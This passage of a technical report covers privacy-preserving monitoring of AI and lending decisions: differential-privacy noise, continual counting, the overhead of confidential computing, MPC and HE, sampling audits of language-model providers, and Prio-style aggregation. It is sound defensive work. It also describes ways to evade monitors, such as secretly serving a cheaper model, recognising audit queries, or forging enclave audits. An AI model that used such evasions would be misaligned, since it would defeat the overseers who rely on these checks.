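Publishing results repeatedly weakens the privacy guarantee. If the monitor published the same count every week for a year with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the 52 figures and reduce the typical error from 14 to 2. The values of ε add up, so 52 releases at 0.1 each have a total ε of 5.2, and the probability of a particular series of results could then change by a factor of 181.

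### Protecting one event or one person

How much noise a monitor needs also depends on what counts as one person's data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. Most people use it once, so hiding a single visit, which is called event-level privacy, is enough. A search engine has the same users day after day, and hiding one search does little for someone whose whole history is revealing. User-level privacy protects the whole history.

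Loan applicants resemble the visitors to the flu website, because most of them apply once. But suppose the lender also reviews existing customers' credit limits every week, and the monitor counts the reductions. With an ε of 0.1 for each event, nobody can learn much about one week's decision on one customer. If the lender cut the same customer's limit every week for a year, the guarantee for the whole pattern would again allow a factor of 181. The monitor would need about 52 times as much noise to protect that customer as well as a one-time applicant.

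### The binary-tree method for running totals

A regulator may want a running total, such as the number of group B applicants the lender has rejected since monitoring began. A rejection in the first week counts toward every later total. If the monitor publishes 1,024 totals and splits its privacy budget ε evenly among them, each gets only ε/1,024. Each total then needs Laplace noise with a scale of 1,024/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2 × 1,024/ε, or about 1,448/ε.

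*Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) describes a much better method, which Dwork and colleagues also published that year. It arranges the weekly counts as the leaves of a binary tree, in which each higher node is the sum of the leaves below it. A tree for eight weeks has nodes for each single week, for weeks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for weeks 1–4 and 5–8, and for all eight. The monitor adds noise to each node once and builds every total from these noisy nodes. The total after seven weeks is the sum of the nodes for weeks 1–4, weeks 5–6 and week 7.

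The figures for 1,024 weeks follow from the shape of the tree:

1. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the tree has 11 levels, counting both the leaves and the top.
2. Each rejection affects one node on each level, or 11 in all. The monitor therefore gives each node a budget of ε/11, which means noise with a scale of 11/ε.
3. Any running total is a sum of at most 10 nodes, one for each 1 in the binary form of the week number. Week 1,023 needs all 10, while week 1,024 needs only the top node.
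4. Each node's noise has a variance of 2 × (11/ε)². Variances of independent noise add up, so the standard deviation of a total is at most √20 × 11/ε, or about 49/ε.

The version in Dwork and colleagues' paper adds one more noise value to the stored count, which raises the standard deviation to about 51.6/ε. With this extra noise, the monitor's memory reveals little about any single event if an intruder or a court order exposes it only once.

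The comparison with 1,448/ε makes the tree look better than it is for a weekly monitor. A simpler method adds noise of scale 1/ε to each week's count and sums the noisy counts. Each rejection belongs to only one week, so the budget doesn't need splitting. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any total.

| Method | 52 releases | 1,024 releases | About 1 million releases (2²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
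| New noise on every total | 74/ε | 1,448/ε | 1.48 million/ε |
| Sum of noisy weekly counts | 10/ε | 45/ε | 1,448/ε |
| Binary tree | 22/ε | 49/ε | 133/ε |

For a year of weekly reports, the simple sum is clearly better than the tree, and the two are about equal after 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years. The tree is worth using for frequent readings, because a monitor that publishes a total every minute reaches 1,024 releases in 17 hours and a million in two years.

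*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method can do much better than the binary tree mechanism over very long periods. With any method, the expected largest error over *n* releases must grow at least as fast as (log *n*)², which is also the tree's growth rate. This holds even if the program knows all the data in advance. Better designs can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

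### Whether noise hides harm to small groups

The most serious objection to adding noise is that it could hide real harm to a minority. Suppose the group sizes are public and the monitor adds noise to each group's approval count with an ε of 0.1. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 14 approvals, which is 2.4 percentage points for the 600 applicants in group A and 3.5 points for the 400 in group B. The noise alone therefore gives the gap between their approval rates a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

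The lender's true gap of 10 points would still trigger the alarm in about nine weeks out of ten. But if the lender approved 176 people in group B instead of 160, the gap would be six points, and the noise would turn this fail into a pass 37% of the time. For a group of 40 people, an error of 14 approvals is 35 points, which would make the weekly figure useless.

The objection therefore holds for strict privacy settings and very small groups. It is much weaker for group B if ε is 1, because the noise then adds only about 0.4 points, while the gap already varies by about three points from week to week by chance.

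The amount of noise needed also depends on how the monitor adds it. Plain Laplace noise added directly to the gap has to cover the worst possible dataset, such as one where a group has only one member and a single decision could change the gap by 100 points. Hamman and colleagues base the noise on the actual dataset and others close to it, which can require far less noise and still meets the formal definition of differential privacy.

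A longer window helps if people apply only once. Over eight weeks, group B has 3,200 applicants, and noise of the same size adds only about half a point to the gap. But the regulator has to wait longer, and a serious problem that lasts one week may disappear in the average. A longer window also doesn't help when the monitor assesses the same customers every week, because protecting all eight of a person's decisions takes eight times as much noise, which cancels the benefit of having eight times as many decisions.

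The regulator could also lower the alarm threshold to allow for the noise. With a threshold of three points instead of five, the six-point gap would go undetected only 18% of the time. But a lender with no gap would set off a false alarm in 41% of weeks, up from 20%. That false alarm rate is acceptable only if an alarm leads to a closer look rather than a fine.

Dwork and colleagues describe another use of thresholds, in which the monitor publishes a new figure only when the old one has become too inaccurate. The amount of noise needed then depends mainly on the number of updates, so a stable metric needs less. A long period without an update also reveals that the true figure has stayed close to the old one, so the method adds noise to the threshold as well.

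For group B, it is probably best to give an accredited auditor private access to the exact counts and publish only noisy figures. The auditor can then investigate a six-point gap without exposing applicants to the report's readers. Hamman and colleagues' compliance team has a similar role, since it sees all the data while the developers see only answers to their queries. But differential privacy does not protect applicants from the auditor, who could use differencing on the exact counts or pass them to the lender. The auditor's access should therefore cover only agreed totals, with a record of every query and penalties for disclosure.

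## What protection costs

Adding noise makes a monitor's results less accurate but takes almost no computing time. Multiparty computation (MPC), homomorphic encryption (HE) and trusted execution environments (TEEs) can keep the results accurate, but they take longer, move more data and cost more money. The size of these increases depends on the method and on what the monitor measures. Published figures also depend on which unprotected system researchers use for comparison.

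### Overhead and baselines

Overhead is the extra amount of a resource that protection requires, divided by the amount the same task uses without protection. If a check takes 10 seconds unprotected and 12 seconds protected, the overhead is 2/10, or 20%. The unprotected system is the baseline. Five quantities matter for a monitor:

- *Latency*: the time from a request to its result.
- *Throughput*: the number of results per second. Protection reduces it, and the loss is again a share of the unprotected figure.
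- *Communication*: the amount of data the parties exchange, and how often one has to wait for another's message.
- *Memory*: the space the calculation needs while it runs.
- *Money*: machine rental, charges for data traffic, and staff time.

Protection can affect a system's throughput and latency by quite different percentages. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that measured language models on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced about 7% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The time to the first token rose by 19%, but only from 24 to 29 milliseconds, which no user would notice.

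The reported loss also depends on the denominator. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report that throughput dropped by 17.7% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 21.1% for a larger Qwen model. But they divided the difference by the protected throughput. Dividing by the unprotected throughput gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. The 17.7% is still useful as a measure of how many more machines an operator would need to do the same work, but it can't be compared with Zhu and colleagues' percentages, which use the unprotected figure.

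The measured overhead of protection can depend on the baseline. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 on Intel processors with TDX. The overhead was 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the hardware, but 3.0% to 7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The lower range applies to a lender that already rents virtual machines, because its workloads already carry the overhead of virtualisation.

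*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its system for running language models in TEEs has no overhead compared with a confidential virtual machine whose GPU is already in confidential mode. That baseline already includes the slowdown from the TEE, so the result shows only that the additional software adds no overhead. KNOX's overhead of less than 1% also leaves out this slowdown.

A slow baseline can also hide overhead. Zhu and colleagues found almost no overhead for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the H100 and concluded that overhead shrinks as models grow. But their version of this model produced only 2.5 tokens per second without protection, or one every 400 milliseconds. Confidential mode had added about half a millisecond per token to the small model, and even ten times that delay would be little more than 1% of 400 milliseconds. With faster software, the large model might well have shown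 a measurable overhead.

### What has to run under protection

Monitoring tasks differ far more in cost than these percentages suggest, because some need only a list of decisions and others need the model.

| Monitoring task | Protected work for 1,000 decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting logged decisions | About 1,000 multiplications and two comparisons | The weekly check of approval rates |
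| Checking a rule over events | An update of the stored state for each event | An alarm after three bad weeks in eight |
| Judging text with a model | 1,000 runs of the judge model | Whether the reason for a rejection fits the file |
| Explaining decisions or testing robustness | Often hundreds of thousands of runs of the monitored model | LIME, general-purpose SHAP, searches for small changes that reverse a decision |
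| Tests that retrain the model | At least one complete training run | Simulated data poisoning |

Counting and rule checking don't involve the model, so the weekly check would take just as long if the lender replaced a small formula with a huge neural network. Rule checks on secret shares took about 0.06 to 1.3 seconds per step in the tests described earlier, and those on encrypted data took about half a second or less with the better algorithm.

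Judging a model, explaining its decisions and testing its robustness all require inference, which means running the trained model on an input. Inference must be protected when one party owns the model, another owns the inputs, and neither will share what it owns. If the lender owns both, it can calculate the explanations without protection and then prove that it did so correctly.

### Inference on confidential GPUs

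Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a machine with eight B200 GPUs in and out of confidential mode, keeping everything else the same. Confidential mode barely slowed calculations inside the GPUs, but it delayed transfers of data and commands into a GPU or between GPUs, because it encrypts all this traffic.

Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sent to start work on the GPU. One model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 of these commands per step to generate the next token for a batch of eight requests, so encryption should add about 2.2 milliseconds to each step. The measured increase was close to this, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

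Software can avoid most of this. If it records the commands once and replays them as a single bundle, the GPU needs far fewer messages. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The software can also copy each token back to the main processor in the background, so the GPU doesn't have to wait. An unmodified version of SGLang, a common program for running language models, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a single GPU. A patched version running a different, larger model lost almost none as the number of simultaneous requests varied.

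Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss for a patched single GPU was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%, so Asad and Grunseid's figure of under 1% is a little too optimistic. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, so an independent repeat of the tests would be useful.

Wang and colleagues' losses of 15.0% and 17.5% on an H100 may also be due largely to software, but they did not investigate the cause. The larger model lost more in their tests, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues found. This is probably because the larger model, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so the GPU has little calculation to do between delays.

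A single latency figure can be misleading. With 32 simultaneous requests, the median time to the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The protected system had reached its limit and requests were queuing, while the unprotected one still had spare capacity. Once both had reached their limits, the difference was only 9.7%.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on requests with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The performance loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. When the output was only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the input.

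This matters for monitoring because a judge model may read a long file and answer with one word, so the low figures for long answers don't apply to it. Dividing the model among the GPUs differently can help. With 256 tokens of output, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters lost 11.1% with 4,000 tokens of input but only 1.9% with 32,000. Its setup didn't split the attention calculation, which relates the words of the input to one another, across GPUs. The setup for MiniMax-M2.7 did, and that model's loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range of input lengths.

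Protection slows metrics more when they require retraining the model. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in confidential mode, and 24% longer when the software stored numbers in eight bits to save time.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time to start a confidential machine. Both matter little for a server that runs all year, but a weekly monitor may have to repeat them for every run. Confidential mode also slows loading. At the transfer speeds they report, copying a 140-gigabyte model into the GPU would take about 40 seconds instead of 3. It uses little memory, reserving 0.7 gigabytes of the GPU's 183.

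### Language models under MPC and HE

Chrapek and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption can take up to 10,000 times as much time and space as ordinary computation, that multiparty computation has similar problems, and that trusted execution environments are the only practical way to protect language models. They are right about chatbots, which need to respond quickly, but a monitor that reports once a week can take much longer to produce a result.

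Language models are hard for these methods because they mix sums and products with other functions, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. Many systems use HE for the sums and products and handle the other functions with oblivious transfer, which garbled circuits also use. *Ironman*, by Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), reports that the first layer of a small image model needs about 34 million of these transfers. Preparing them took 51% to 69% of the total running time in the systems tested. A proposed accelerator prepares them 39 to 237 times as fast as an ordinary processor, but this makes the whole calculation only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast. If the transfers take 60% of the time, even eliminating that time would make the whole calculation only 2.5 times as fast.

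*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported about five minutes per token for the original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using very short inputs and secret shares held by three servers. For homomorphic encryption, *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reported 10.4 minutes to process one short text on a single GPU with BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. Newer systems may well be faster.

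| Method and source | Model | Hardware | Adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | One H100 | Hostile host software | 7% and 0% lower throughput |
| TEE, Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | Intel processors, no GPU | Hostile host software | 5.5–10.7% overhead |
| TEE, Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion; Qwen3, 30 billion | One H100 | Hostile host software | 15.0% and 17.5% lower throughput |
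| TEE, Asad and Grunseid, unpatched | Qwen3, 8 billion | One B200 | Hostile host software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| TEE, Asad and Grunseid, patched | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One B200 | Hostile host software | Median 1.2% lower throughput, at most 6.5% |
| TEE, Asad and Grunseid, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four or eight B200s | Hostile host software | 1.5% or 3% lower throughput; 14% on eight with short answers |
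| MPC, PUMA | LLaMA, 7 billion | Three servers without GPUs, fast local network | Semi-honest, at most one of three | 5 minutes per token* |
| HE, THOR | BERT-base, 0.11 billion | One GPU | Semi-honest server | 10.4 minutes per text* |

\* A total time, not comparable with the percentages or with the other starred row.

Each percentage compares a protected system with an unprotected one on the same type of hardware. The models, software and loads differ between rows, so a gap of a few points means little. The rows also assume different adversaries, as the TEE rows assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware, while the MPC and HE rows assume that the parties follow the protocol.

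PUMA's overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Its five minutes per token is about 40,000 times the 7.6 milliseconds that Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took on an unprotected H100. Chrapek and colleagues' processors took less than 200 milliseconds per token without a GPU, and PUMA's time is 1,500 times 200 milliseconds. The second comparison is fairer because PUMA's servers had no GPUs either.

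A judge model that answers yes or no would take three and a half days to give 1,000 answers at five minutes each. Loan files are much longer than PUMA's inputs, so the real time would be longer. With THOR, 1,000 short texts would keep one GPU busy for just over a week. Running a judge weekly under MPC or HE is therefore only just conceivable for small models or short texts, and a regulator would be unwise to depend on it.

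### Why explanations multiply the price

The price of a protected explanation audit is roughly

number of decisions × model runs per decision × price of one protected run.

General-purpose SHAP and LIME, and many robustness tests, require running the model hundreds of times per decision. At 500 runs per decision, an audit of 1,000 decisions requires 500,000 runs.

Half a million runs would take 7.4 hours on an unprotected H100 and 7.6 hours on a protected one, at the rates Zhu and colleagues measured for full batches of requests to the 8-billion-parameter model. The same number of runs would take almost five years with PUMA, at five minutes per run.

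The same problem arises when several organisations train a model together and want to know how much each contributed. In *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022), one protocol tests an encrypted model for every subset of the participants. Ten participants have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each extra participant roughly doubles that number. The participants also have to help with each test by calculating the neural network steps that HE handles badly.

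A method designed for one type of model can avoid most of these runs. Jetchev and Vuille's *XorSHAP* calculates SHAP values under MPC for decision-tree models, which are common in lending. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below a threshold, and each path through them ends in a score.

With 100 features, the definition of SHAP involves 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, too many for any computer to go through. But if a tree has at most four tests on any path, only the features in those tests can affect that path's score, and four features have only 16 subsets. TreeSHAP, the standard method for unprotected trees, uses this shortcut.

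Under MPC, the model is secret too, so the parties can't know which feature a question is about. XorSHAP keeps the shortcut but has to allow for every feature at each question. For *T* trees of depth *D* and *M* features, the work grows in proportion to

*T* × *D* × 2*ᴰ* × max(*M*, 2*ᴰ*),

compared with *T* × *D*² × 2*ᴰ* for TreeSHAP. For 60 trees of depth 4 and 100 features, that is 384,000 against 15,360, or 25 times as much. Each step also takes longer, because the parties carry it out on secret shares.

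Jetchev and Vuille report 7.5 minutes for 100 decisions with a model of this size. They assume two semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer that supplies the random numbers. The calculation took about two minutes. The rest is the estimated time to transfer 4.6 gigabytes per party at 120 megabits per second, so a connection ten times as fast would cut the total to less than three minutes.

The reported time of 4.5 seconds per decision is an average over a batch of 100, and a single explanation might take longer. The trees and data were random, but this shouldn't affect the running time much, because the protocol performs the same steps whatever the values are.

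### A budget for the weekly count

The costs of the lender's weekly check depend on the following assumptions:

- A machine rents for $0.40 an hour, close to the price of Schnabl and colleagues' enclave machine. Each run uses at least five minutes, to allow for start-up and attestation.
- In the unprotected version, the lender and the agency send their lists to an auditor, with one bit per applicant in each list.
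- In the MPC version, each share takes up 8 bytes and a third machine supplies the triples for multiplication. For each applicant, the lender and the agency each send two numbers and receive three from the third machine.
- In the HE version, a ciphertext consists of 2 × 8,192 numbers of 218 bits each, a typical size for a short calculation. The lender and the agency send one ciphertext each.
- All parties follow the protocol.

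| Method | Machines | Calculation | Data per week | Machine cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1 | Under 1 second | 250 bytes | 3 cents |
| TEE | 1 | Under 1 second | A few kilobytes | 3 cents |
| MPC | 3 | About 1 second | 80 kilobytes | 10 cents |
| HE | 2 | About 1 second | 0.9 megabytes | 7 cents |

The times are estimates based on the number of operations. The data figures for MPC leave out the final comparison, which adds little. Those for HE leave out the encryption keys, which the agency sends only once. The HE version also omits the step that hides the size of the gap from the agency.

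Multiparty computation sends 320 times as much data as the unprotected check, but the total is only about 4 megabytes for a year of monitoring.

Staff time costs far more than machines. Suppose that testing the ordinary check takes two working days, or $1,600 at $100 an hour. If the protected version costs ten times as much to test, as LinkedIn's did, testing it would cost $16,000. The three MPC machines would take about 3,000 years to cost that much.

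### A budget for a daily explanation audit

Now suppose that the lender has grown and decides 1,000 applications a day. The auditor holds the application files, the lender holds the model, and the auditor wants a SHAP explanation of every decision. The machine prices stay the same, with these further assumptions:

- The model has 60 trees of depth 4 and uses 100 features, as in Jetchev and Vuille's test.
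- The unprotected and TEE versions use TreeSHAP. This takes roughly 15 million basic steps for 1,000 decisions, which an ordinary processor can do in under a second.
- The MPC version runs XorSHAP ten times in a row, with 100 decisions each time. It uses three machines throughout, and the cloud companies charge $0.09 per gigabyte for all the data.
- The HE version uses general-purpose SHAP with 500 model runs per decision, and each encrypted run takes one second. This is a guess for illustration, not a measurement.

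| Method | Machine time | Data | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5 minutes, mostly start-up | About 1 megabyte | 3 cents | $12 |
| TEE | 5 minutes, mostly start-up | About 1 megabyte | 3 cents | $12 |
| MPC | 75 minutes on each of three machines | 92 gigabytes | $10 | $3,600 |
| HE | 139 hours in total | Not included | $56 | $20,000 |

MPC costs $10 a day, or one cent per loan decision, which a lender can easily afford. Data traffic accounts for more than $8 of the daily total. Putting the two parties in the same data centre might avoid most of that charge, but it would also make it easier for one intruder to attack both.

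The overhead of the MPC version depends on the baseline. Its 75 minutes are at least 4,500 times as long as TreeSHAP would take, but only about 20 times as long as the roughly four minutes that SPATIAL's general SHAP service would need.

The $10 for MPC covers only a semi-honest lender. Protection against a malicious one would cost more, and so would replacing the trusted dealer.

The HE figure is the least certain. For one machine to finish the audit within 24 hours, each encrypted run could take at most 0.17 seconds. If each run took one second, the audit would need six machines to meet that deadline. But if the lender could pack 100 altered copies of an application into each ciphertext and process them in one second, the audit would take one machine 1.4 hours and cost about 56 cents.

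The TEE is by far the cheapest option if it runs at an independent cloud company. If it runs on the lender's own server, inspecting the sealed machine four times a year, at an assumed $1,000 per inspection, would cost more than MPC.

These budgets exclude zero-knowledge proofs that the lender's declared model made the decisions. Such proofs would add about 12 minutes a day for a small neural network.

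If the lender used a language model instead of decision trees, XorSHAP would not apply, and the audit would need the half million runs described above. Suppose a GPU rents for $4 an hour and a confidential one rents for the same price. At the processing rates Zhu and colleagues measured, the audit would cost about $29.50 a day unprotected and $30.50 protected. A TEE is the only one of the three methods that could finish a daily audit of a model that size on time.

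## How protected monitoring can be made to scale

At the speeds in the previous section, explaining 1,000 decisions by a language model would take almost five years with MPC. Faster computers won't make this practical soon, so a monitor for a large system has to do less protected work. It can check fewer responses, protect a smaller part of the calculation, or add up many people's data before anyone sees it. It can also do some of the work in advance, use special chips, or combine methods. Most of these options weaken a guarantee or add an assumption.

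### Checking a random sample

Suppose that a share *q* of a system's responses is wrong, perhaps because the operator secretly uses a cheaper model for them. The monitor checks each response with probability α, and a check always recognises a wrong one. The chance of catching at least one wrong response among *n* is then

1 − (1 − α*q*)ⁿ.

If 1% of responses are wrong and the monitor checks one in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of catching the operator within 100,000 responses and a 99.995% chance within a million.

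The number of checks needed depends on how often the operator cheats and hardly changes with the number of responses. A monitor needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching an operator that cheats on 1% of responses, whether the system gives a million responses or a billion. Sampling reduces the checking much less for the lender, which makes only 1,000 decisions a week. If ten of those were wrong, the monitor would have to check about 260 to have the same chance of finding one.

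Sampling works badly for rare harms. If one response in a million reveals a customer's file, the monitor must check about three million responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Sampling also fails if the operator can predict which responses will be checked. The operator must therefore commit to each response before it learns the sample, and it must not be able to recognise test queries.

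### Random audits of language models

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, apply sampling to companies that sell access to language models. Such a company could save money by using a smaller model than it advertises, or by storing numbers less precisely. It could also bill customers for tokens that the model never produced. The audit works as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its full-precision model.
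2. For each answer, the server records the scores that the model gave to candidate tokens at each step. It sends the customer a commitment to these scores with the answer.
3. The auditor sends queries like any other customer. After receiving an answer, it reveals that it is the auditor and asks for a proof.
4. A protected program reruns the committed model on the query and reports how far its scores differ from the recorded ones.

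The rerun can't simply compare the two answers, because rounding errors on GPUs vary from run to run. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. The program therefore forces the committed model to choose the same tokens as the original run, and compares only the probabilities at each step. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 in 0.017% of steps when the company was honest. This rose to 1.7% when it used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and to 11% when it used the 8-billion-parameter version. (The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 60/40 and 50/50 differ by 0.1.)

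A single check detects only some of the cheating. It caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those computed with 8-bit numbers. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would raise a false alarm. They extrapolated this from only a few thousand honest answers, none of which did.

One proposal is to send 3,000 queries a day and raise the alarm if at least four answers look suspicious. A company that cheats on 10% of queries, with a 1% chance of detection each time, would set off the alarm about one day in three, so it would almost certainly be caught within a month. But if it cheated on only 1% of queries, the alarm would go off about once in ten years. An auditor could detect cheating much better by adding up suspicious answers over several months, although it would then need a more reliable estimate of the false alarm rate.

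Recording the scores reduced throughput by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. For a company that answers 300 million queries a day, 3,000 daily audits cover only one query in 100,000, so the proofs would take less than 1% as long as answering all the queries. For a company that answers 300,000 queries a day, proofs for the same number of audits would take four to nine times as long as answering all the queries.

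Guo and colleagues ran their prototype's proofs in an Intel TDX enclave, although they claim to detect cheating without trusted hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that each sampled answer carries a full zero-knowledge proof. Guo's design allows such proofs, but the published speeds are for the enclave. If the company owns the machine running the enclave, it could use the physical attacks described earlier to forge a clean audit.

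The method also assumes that the company treats the auditor like any other customer. A company that used the cheaper model only for long documents would pass if the auditor sent only short questions.

### Protecting only the metric

The monitor can often leave the model in its normal environment and protect only the metric calculation. The European recruitment platform's measurement was fast because its model ran outside the protected computation.

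This can work even for explanations. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether postcodes count more heavily against group B. The lender can use ordinary software to calculate the SHAP credit for each applicant's postcode, then split the 1,000 credits into secret shares. The agency splits its group labels into secret shares too, and the two compute each group's average credit under MPC. This takes about as many secure multiplications as the weekly check, so the machines would cost about ten cents, compared with $10 for calculating all the explanations under MPC.

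The cheaper version doesn't show that the credits are right. To check them, the auditor can first have the lender commit to all the credits. The auditor then chooses 100 applicants at random and recomputes their explanations under MPC, which costs about $1. If the lender falsified 5% of the credits, the sample would have more than a 99% chance of including a false one. The lender must also prove that it used the committed model for the recomputed explanations, or it could substitute a different model that matches its false credits.

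The approach doesn't work when the auditor has test questions that the operator must not see. The model then has to run on those questions under protection.

### Adding up reports from many people

In the weekly check, the lender supplies the decisions and has a reason to falsify them. The applicants could supply them instead. Each applicant's phone would put a 1 in one of four slots (group A approved, group A rejected, group B approved or group B rejected) and a 0 in the others. It would then split the number in each slot into two secret shares and send one to each of two independent servers. Each server would add up its shares for each slot, and adding the two servers' sums together would give 300, 300, 160 and 240.

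A dishonest applicant could put 1,000 in a slot instead of 1, and neither server would notice, because all shares look random. *Prio* (2017) prevents this with a secret-shared proof. A slot *x* contains 0 or 1 exactly when *x* × (*x* − 1) = 0. The servers could check this with a secure multiplication for every slot, but the phone already knows *x* and can do the multiplications itself. It encodes the inputs and results in polynomials and sends shares of these to the servers, which test them at one random point. The servers need to communicate very little, even for a long report.

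With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the same data without protection, compared with 267 times slower for a system that used ordinary zero-knowledge proofs. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, a phone or computer needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers, and the servers needed less than 2 milliseconds on average to process them. At that rate, they could process a million surveys in about half an hour.

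The proof shows only that a report has the right form. If the lender invented 37 approved applicants from group B, each with a valid report, group B's approval rate would rise to 197 out of 437, or 45.1%, and the lender would pass. An independent application portal could prevent this by giving each real applicant a token that allows one report.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is developing a common protocol for such systems. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare Research and Mozilla began work on it in February 2021. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), the October 2026 version, is still a draft. The protocol uses two servers, and neither sees any individual's data as long as at least one is honest.

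This doesn't guarantee correct totals, because a server that adds 20 to its share of a total changes the published figure by 20. The lender therefore shouldn't run either server. The draft also limits what anyone can learn by comparing totals. It counts each report at most once and, since its 11th version, has not allowed the same batch of reports to be collected more than once.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies the calculations that the protocol can use. Prio3, based on Prio, handles counts, sums and histograms. Poplar1 finds entries that many people share. A monitor could use it to find the most common reasons for rejection without seeing the rare ones.

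Mozilla has tested Prio in its Firefox browser, and Apple and Google used a version of it to collect statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notification system. These deployments show that the method can handle very large numbers of devices, but they did not monitor AI systems.

### Aggregation in a TEE with differential privacy

A TEE can replace the two servers. Each phone checks the attestation and encrypts its report for the attested program, which adds up the reports and publishes only a noisy total. Google has used such a system to discover new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard.

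Results are much more accurate when a protected program adds the noise than when each person's phone does. With an ε of 0.1, a phone that adds its own noise could report a yes-or-no answer truthfully only 52.5% of the time and would have to give the opposite answer otherwise. A total estimated from 1,000 such answers would typically be off by about 316. A TEE can add noise once to the total, for a typical error of 14. With two servers, each can add enough noise to protect people even if the other is dishonest, which raises the error to about 20.

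A TEE can also calculate things that Prio can't, such as a judge model's rating of each conversation. But everyone then depends on one type of hardware. The operator could restart the program many times on the same reports and average the results to remove the noise, unless the program keeps a record of earlier releases that the operator can't roll back.

### Preparing in advance

The parties can do much of the MPC work before the data arrive, as with the multiplication triples for the weekly check. This doesn't weaken any guarantee if they generate the triples together, but the total work stays the same. Working ahead therefore helps a monitor that is busy for one hour a week far more than one that runs at full capacity all day.

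Prepared material also takes up storage space, because the parties can use each piece only once. The lender would need about 24 kilobytes to store the week's 1,000 triples. The 34 million oblivious transfers for the first layer of a small image model take up about half a gigabyte for each party, and the next image needs a new set.

Special hardware can speed up the preparation. Lin and colleagues place their accelerator for oblivious transfers next to the memory, since moving data takes much of the time. They simulated the whole system but did not build the chip. The speed-ups of 39 and 237 times mentioned earlier are the best results for two versions with different amounts of fast memory. In the least favourable settings, they were 3.7 and 5 times as fast as an ordinary processor. A test on a real GPU gave a speed-up of 5.9 times.

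The network also limits how much the chip helps. For a large version of GPT-2, the simulated chip cut the total time from 2,349 to 739 seconds on a fast connection, a factor of 3.2. On a slower connection with a 20-millisecond delay, it cut the time from 2,538 to 1,555 seconds, a factor of 1.6. Using independent hosts in different places is safer, but they are likely to have the slower connection and so gain less from the chip.

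Researchers have also designed chips for HE. The designs F1 (2021) and CraterLake (2022) ran thousands of times as fast as ordinary processors, but again only in simulations. With a real chip, any savings would also depend on the rental price. In the explanation audit budgeted earlier, HE took an assumed 139 machine hours a day at $0.40 an hour. A chip 100 times as fast would finish in 1.4 hours, but it would save money only if it rented for less than $40 an hour.

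### Combining methods

One method can sometimes make up for another's weakness. *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Trusted Execution Technology* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) uses a TEE instead of bootstrapping to remove noise from HE ciphertexts. A cloud server trains an encrypted model on encrypted data and regularly sends ciphertexts to the TEE, which holds the key. The TEE decrypts them, encrypts them again without the accumulated noise, and returns them.

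Liu and Zhang tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using one core of a laptop processor. For each batch of 128 images, making predictions took 34 seconds and updating the model took 205 seconds. Decrypting and re-encrypting during the updates took less than half a second. After five passes through new training data, the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 75%, compared with 86% for ordinary training. At these speeds, the five passes would take about three hours.

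The TEE runs only a small amount of code, so an attacker has fewer opportunities, and the rest of the work can run on any hardware. But the TEE holds the key, so anyone who breaks it can decrypt everything. It also doesn't check whether the server trained the model correctly.

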